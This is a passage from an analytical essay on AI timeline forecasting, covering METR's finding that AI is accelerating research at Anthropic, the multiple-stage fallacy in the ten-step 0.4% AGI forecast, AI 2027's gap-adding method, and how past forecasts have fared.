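Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI automation a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. (She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

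Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If both used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.
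2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, tripling that pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times.
3. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. That brings her to roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

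An informal poll of Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12-fold, but METR gave such polls little weight because people had answered them quickly. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down.

The effect looks smaller when estimated from coding output. Kwa calculates that if coding was half of a researcher's job and AI made code output eight times as large, the researcher's total output rose 2.8-fold (the square root of eight). Using 2.8 in the first two of Cotra's steps, with compute and methods contributing equally, makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. But Kwa's figure excludes help with work other than coding, and his note is from July, so 1.3 is probably too low for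 October.

### A lasting acceleration or a single jump?

After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at OpenAI became roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may be getting the same benefit later. On this account, each company sped up once, and coding agents can't explain OpenAI's speedup because they weren't good enough in 2024.

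The 2024 change is well documented. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April of that year. METR's own figures are also consistent with the late-arrival theory, because the acceleration since October 2025 is only 1.4-fold when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two other explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

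Alternatively, one unusually good model may make the trend look steeper than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but thinks the company's unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress also became 1.63 times as fast. That acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate but still substantial.

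The late-arrival theory is plausible and hard to rule out without the redacted evidence. Progress over the next year or so should help distinguish it from a feedback loop. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new pace. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, progress should keep accelerating, unless new ideas get harder to find just as quickly.

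That last condition determines whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose each advance makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next advance requires 1.3 times as much work, it takes 87% as long as the one before. If it requires twice as much work, it takes a third longer, even with AI's help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases a much earlier forecast partly on METR's figures.

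### Bottlenecks move

Speeding up one stage of research often leaves people waiting for the next. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

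Science can speed up even as its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8. If AI raises those numbers to 20 and 12, the backlog grows four times as fast as before, but the laboratory tests 50% more hypotheses. Measuring AI's effect by counting new hypotheses would overstate this gain, because that count doubles.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and covers many kinds of research, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about one AI company. Anthropic can run many of its experiments on computers, whereas a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow. But Chan and colleagues point to possible bottlenecks in AI research too, including limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work.

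### When the attributes converge and when they separate

Attributes are most likely to reach their thresholds at about the same time when the work happens on computers and a program can check the result. In such work, better algorithms make each attempt cheaper, and buyers can spend the savings on more attempts and get better results. Automatic checks also reduce the need for supervision. In coding and mathematics, therefore, one attribute shouldn't stay far ahead of the others for long, provided there are enough chips.

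Cheap attempts are much less useful for work that is hard to check. A company can generate 100 business strategies for a few dollars, but it can't tell which is best without trying them or paying someone with good judgement to choose. Quality and independence can lag years behind cost in this kind of work.

One attribute can also lag behind the others when it depends on something that AI research doesn't speed up, such as building a power station, changing a law or following patients for a year. Faster research can widen the gap. If new models arrive twice as often but medical approval takes as long as before, an approved product will be twice as many versions behind the best model when hospitals first use it. AI might eventually shorten approval by helping to design trials or analyse their results.

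## Combining the attributes into a forecast

A milestone that sets thresholds on several attributes is reached when AI passes the last one. If AI becomes good enough at bookkeeping in 2027, cheap enough in 2028 and reliable enough to leave alone in 2031, then cheap unsupervised bookkeeping arrives in 2031. This assumes that AI stays above each threshold after passing it, but it can fall back. Waymo's cars drove on freeways for a while and then had to stop, and a chip shortage can push a price back up. After such a reversal, the milestone is reached only when AI meets all the thresholds at the same time.

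Forecasters usually have odds for each attribute rather than a date. Suppose cost, quality and independence each have even odds of reaching their thresholds by 2030, and progress on one doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance of reaching all three by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For even odds of reaching all three, each attribute would need odds of about 79%. The median date for reaching all three is therefore later than the latest of their individual median dates.

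The 12.5% depends on the attributes being statistically independent. The chance rises to 50% if they always arrive together and falls to zero if at least one is always late.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 forecast, that transformative AGI has a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043, multiplies ten probabilities.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
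|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
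| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The last five numbers are the odds that events such as wars or pandemics do not delay AGI past 2043 when it would otherwise have arrived in time, not the odds of avoiding such events altogether.

The ten probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps are related, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of A and B is always the chance of A times the chance of B *given A*. If the forecast is wrong, the error is in the probabilities or the choice of steps.

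Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is about 58%, and it would have to be 93% for the product to reach even odds.

They argued that they had avoided two ways the method could go wrong, one of which is overlooking parallel paths to the same outcome. They deliberately made their steps general, so the first step covers any algorithms that work. Their one firm technical assumption is that the AI will run on electrically powered semiconductor chips made in expensive factories.

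The other is to use unconditional odds, the chance of each step in the world as it is today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they instead imagined a world on course for transformative AGI, where chips are already cheap and efficient and factories are built far faster than now. They thought such a world would also have a higher risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders said their unconditional odds for chips and power would have been much lower than 46%.

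### Why long chains come out too low

Many readers doubted that anyone can do this reliably ten times in a row. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. If you list enough stages and give each one moderate odds, almost anything looks unlikely. His best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 article on Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and got about 2%.

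One commenter on the forum thought it premature to call this a fallacy based on two examples, since businesses use the same method to predict how many website visitors will become customers. But a business can calculate its conditional odds by counting how many people who reached one stage went on to the next, whereas a forecaster has to imagine them.

To see how large the error can be, take five steps that each have 50% odds. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 3.1%. Now suppose that the world is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast world each step has a 90% chance, and in the slow one it has 10%. Each step still has 50% odds when considered alone, but the chance of all five is

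½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

That is more than nine times as high. If the first step succeeds, the probability that this is the fast world rises from 50% to 90%, so the probability of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The correct conditional probabilities for the five steps are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. A forecaster who wrote down 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 70% would be making some allowance for the connection between steps, but would still get only 9.6% for all five.

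In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Newman describes two scenarios similar to these. In his slow scenario, AI keeps improving at problems with definite answers, but agents disappoint and adoption is patchy. In his fast scenario, AI speeds up AI research, and most indicators advance together: reasoning extends to messier work, agents become harder to trick, and businesses beyond the early adopters start using them. He expected major progress on nearly all of his indicators by 2026 if the fast scenario was right.

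The results so far are mixed. Progress in mathematics and coding has been at least as fast as his fast scenario required, and spending on data centres has kept growing. But AI still lags on judgement, learning on the job and extensive use by businesses. The attributes are clearly connected, though less tightly than in the two-world example.

The first five numbers in the ten-step forecast are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%. They don't climb as the example would suggest. That doesn't prove there is a mistake, because $25 an hour may be much harder to reach than the steps before it.

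### Steps that can make up for one another

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the forum discussion, which was that many of the steps were not separate requirements. Better algorithms reduce the computing power an AI needs, so it makes little sense to ask whether there will be "enough" of either one alone. The quality of robot an AI needs also depends on how clever the AI is.

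Christiano compared the forecast to adding up five random quantities and asking whether the total will be above average. The probability is 50%, since a high value can offset a low one, but requiring all five to be above average would give 3.1%. He argued that conditional probabilities don't solve this, because something can go wrong at one step without ruling out AGI by 2043.

This objection is stronger for some steps than for others. The definition of transformative AGI includes a limit on cost, so highly capable robots can't compensate for an AI that costs $500 an hour. But it doesn't mention learning faster than people. Christiano pointed out that people can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and the forecast covered 20 years. Sanders agreed that learning at a human pace wouldn't be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but said it would be if AGI came in 2038, leaving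 only a few years for training. The 40% therefore depends heavily on when the first step happens.

Christiano also used self-driving cars to check the forecast's computing estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Driving seems to use a good part of the brain, perhaps a tenth, yet Christiano thought self-driving cars in 2023 ran on about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sanders called this an excellent argument but didn't think it settled much, because he wouldn't have expected a Waymo car to cope well in a new city. Waymo has since expanded to more than a dozen areas, which weakens his reply.

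Another commenter noticed that the forecast includes five events that could derail progress toward AGI and none that could restore it. A race between governments, an investment boom, or an expensive superintelligent system that made key discoveries might do so. If each had a 5% chance of being enough, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to over 14%. At 1% each, it would rise to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and that it led to much higher numbers.

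### The ten steps in 2026

Evidence since 2023 has supported the software steps most. AI already does some skilled work for only a few dollars an hour, so the 16% estimate for cost looks too low. The 40% estimate for learning also looks too low.

Even if the first three steps were certain and the other seven probabilities stayed the same, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be only about 10%, or 17% if the robot step were dropped. Most of the remaining doubt would concern factories, power plants, regulation and war. A mathematics benchmark provides very little evidence about these.

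The main disagreement is over whether those seven numbers should stay the same. Sanders thought that he and Christiano differed most on how fast AI would improve itself. If AI speeds up research a great deal, it could also design better robots, make more use of each chip and attract more money for factories. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic supports Christiano on software, but nobody has yet shown a similar acceleration in building factories.

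The 0.4% estimate was too low even for its demanding milestone, since Sanders conceded that it omitted something that could raise it several times over. The estimate also doesn't apply to looser definitions of AGI, such as AI that is merely as smart as people or that doubles the size of the world economy. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given those higher odds.

### Adding time for the gaps

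*AI 2027* forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive by adding up delays rather than multiplying probabilities. It first used a trend on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, to estimate when AI would match strong human engineers on that test. It then added time for the ways the job differs from the test, such as working in huge codebases, getting by without immediate scores, and doing the work cheaply and quickly enough.

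Suppose AI will match the engineers in January 2027. Learning to handle large codebases takes six more months, working without instant scores takes five, and reaching the required cost and speed takes seven. Adding these gaps puts the arrival of the superhuman coder 18 months later, in July 2028. If developers can work on all three gaps at once, only the longest matters and the date is August 2027. Adding the gaps is right only if each figure is the extra time needed after the earlier gaps have closed.

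One advantage of this method is that a difficult threshold delays the milestone but doesn't rule it out. If a forecast instead multiplies the probabilities of meeting each threshold by 2043, an attribute that misses the deadline by a month counts the same as one that never meets its threshold. The drawback of this method is that only the starting trend comes from measurements. The estimates of the gaps rest mostly on judgement, and an overlooked gap adds nothing to the forecast.

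*AI 2027* also had to estimate the time between AI that can do all the coding and AI that can do all the research. As a commenter on the newsletter Interconnects summarises the reasoning, people working without AI might need about five years to make this progress, but they would have superhuman coders to help them. If those coders made research five times as fast throughout, it would take one year.

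In 2025, a physicist published a long critique of the *AI 2027* model, and one of the model's authors accepted some of the physicist's points. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised the critique's substance but thought it held the forecast to the standards of a physics model.

That December, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it forecast that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. The new model relied on METR's time horizons. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, this approach had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

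Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the trend. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. It would reach 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of one person's work, after 14 doublings, which take a little over four years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches that length in about two years and four months and becomes infinite after three years. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first, since the second doubling comes only 11 days sooner on the faster one.

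By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. If uplift is 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 5 after three doublings, or 18 months. Uplift is closer to the milestone than a test score is, but companies have to estimate it, and their staff may overstate how much the tools help.

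### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

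They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say such AI could automate all white-collar work, but they don't predict that employers will have adopted it by then.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. They infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, because METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the twofold acceleration (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November. They combined the new estimate with several simpler projections.

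| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast | February 2027 |
| Extending AI's skill at choosing research directions in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speedup gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
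| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support for their dates than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on about a year of evidence from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was a one-time jump, most of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. Treating these forecasts as independent is the same mistake as treating connected steps as independent, except that here it makes forecasters too confident.

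The project's dates have also moved in both directions. It published later dates in December 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds in public, but a forecast that moves this much in a year needs a wide margin of error.

Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings before he began to doubt the conclusions people were drawing from them. His first objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which is little evidence of whether AI will soon beat experts at everything else. Other fields may need data that no amount of AI research can supply quickly.

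Tadepalli also thinks computing power for experiments explains more of the acceleration than METR allows. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic may have given its researchers much more compute for experiments, as any company would if AI had made them more productive. He cites a model in which doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which is a little under a third of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale.

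Third, Tadepalli disputes the informal poll in which Anthropic's staff reported working about 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which he converts to a speedup of only about 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so his figure excludes any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

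Finally, he argues that Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field is hard to explain if better internal models keep a company ahead. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

These objections weaken the forecast for virtually all expert work more than the forecast for AI research. The straight-line projection of research skill reaches 2027 without assuming that AI speeds up research any further, so it holds even if METR's 80% is too high, provided that Anthropic keeps up its recent pace. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore a serious possibility. The forecast for virtually all expert work needs a further step for which METR offers no evidence, and 65% looks much too high.

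### How earlier forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that they usually underestimated progress, although sceptics of short timelines often say that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18.

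The size of the errors depends on the attribute.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Ability: LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Ability: METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
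| Ability: solving a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Adoption: share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

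Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They underestimated adoption only slightly and were right about the wider economy. Doubling the speed of every forecast because of the mathematics results would have made the economic forecast inaccurate.

Todd's forecasts were better than most but still underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030 and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. However, his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. He blames the underestimates on two mistakes in particular. He often assumed that progress would fall halfway back to its pace before 2024, and he treated low scores as if improvement came in equal steps. On a difficult test, going from 2%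 to 4% can be as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

Progress has been similarly uneven relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to about 75%. But the largest AI company was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in the scenario. And if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

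*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, which have a worse record than the forecasts on Todd's list. By August, five of the 12 had been settled and only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and one that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, so this record is compatible with Todd's results. Neither list is a random sample, and Todd's successes and failures are not independent, because one period of unexpectedly fast progress could have outpaced most of the forecasts on his list.

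### A template for a forecast

A forecast should state a threshold for each attribute, a date range for reaching it, and how the attributes are connected. The table gives an example for one milestone, AI agents fixing most software bugs at American companies. The dates and odds are invented to show how the calculation works. Each range runs from the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of reaching the threshold to the year by which they see a 90% chance.

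| Attribute | Threshold | Date range | Odds by the end of 2030: fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | An accepted fix costs half as much as an engineer's, including checking | 2026–2031 | 95% | 80% |
| Availability | Any company can buy enough copies at peak hours | 2027–2033 | 70% | 85% |
| Quality | Reviewers accept fixes as often as a colleague's | 2026–2034 | 95% | 60% |
| Independence | Nine in ten fixes need no help | 2028–2036 | 90% | 30% |
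| Speed | An accepted fix takes less than a working day | 2026–2031 | 95% | 80% |
| Adoption | Agents make more than half of all fixes | 2029–2042 | 60% | 15% |
| **All six** | **All of the above at once** | | **32%** | **1.5%** |

This forecast assumes that the two worlds are equally likely and that the attributes are independent within each world. Availability is worse in the fast world because better agents attract more customers than the chips can serve. The overall chance by the end of 2030 is the average of the two worlds' chances, 32% and 1.5%, or about 17%. Averaging each row first and then multiplying, as if the attributes were unrelated, would give 10%.

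The table also shows that this forecaster would learn more from a good survey of how companies use agents than from another study of token prices. Assuming the cost threshold is certain to be met in both worlds raises the 17% forecast by only about one point. Raising the odds of adoption in the fast world from 60% to 90% raises the forecast to 25%.
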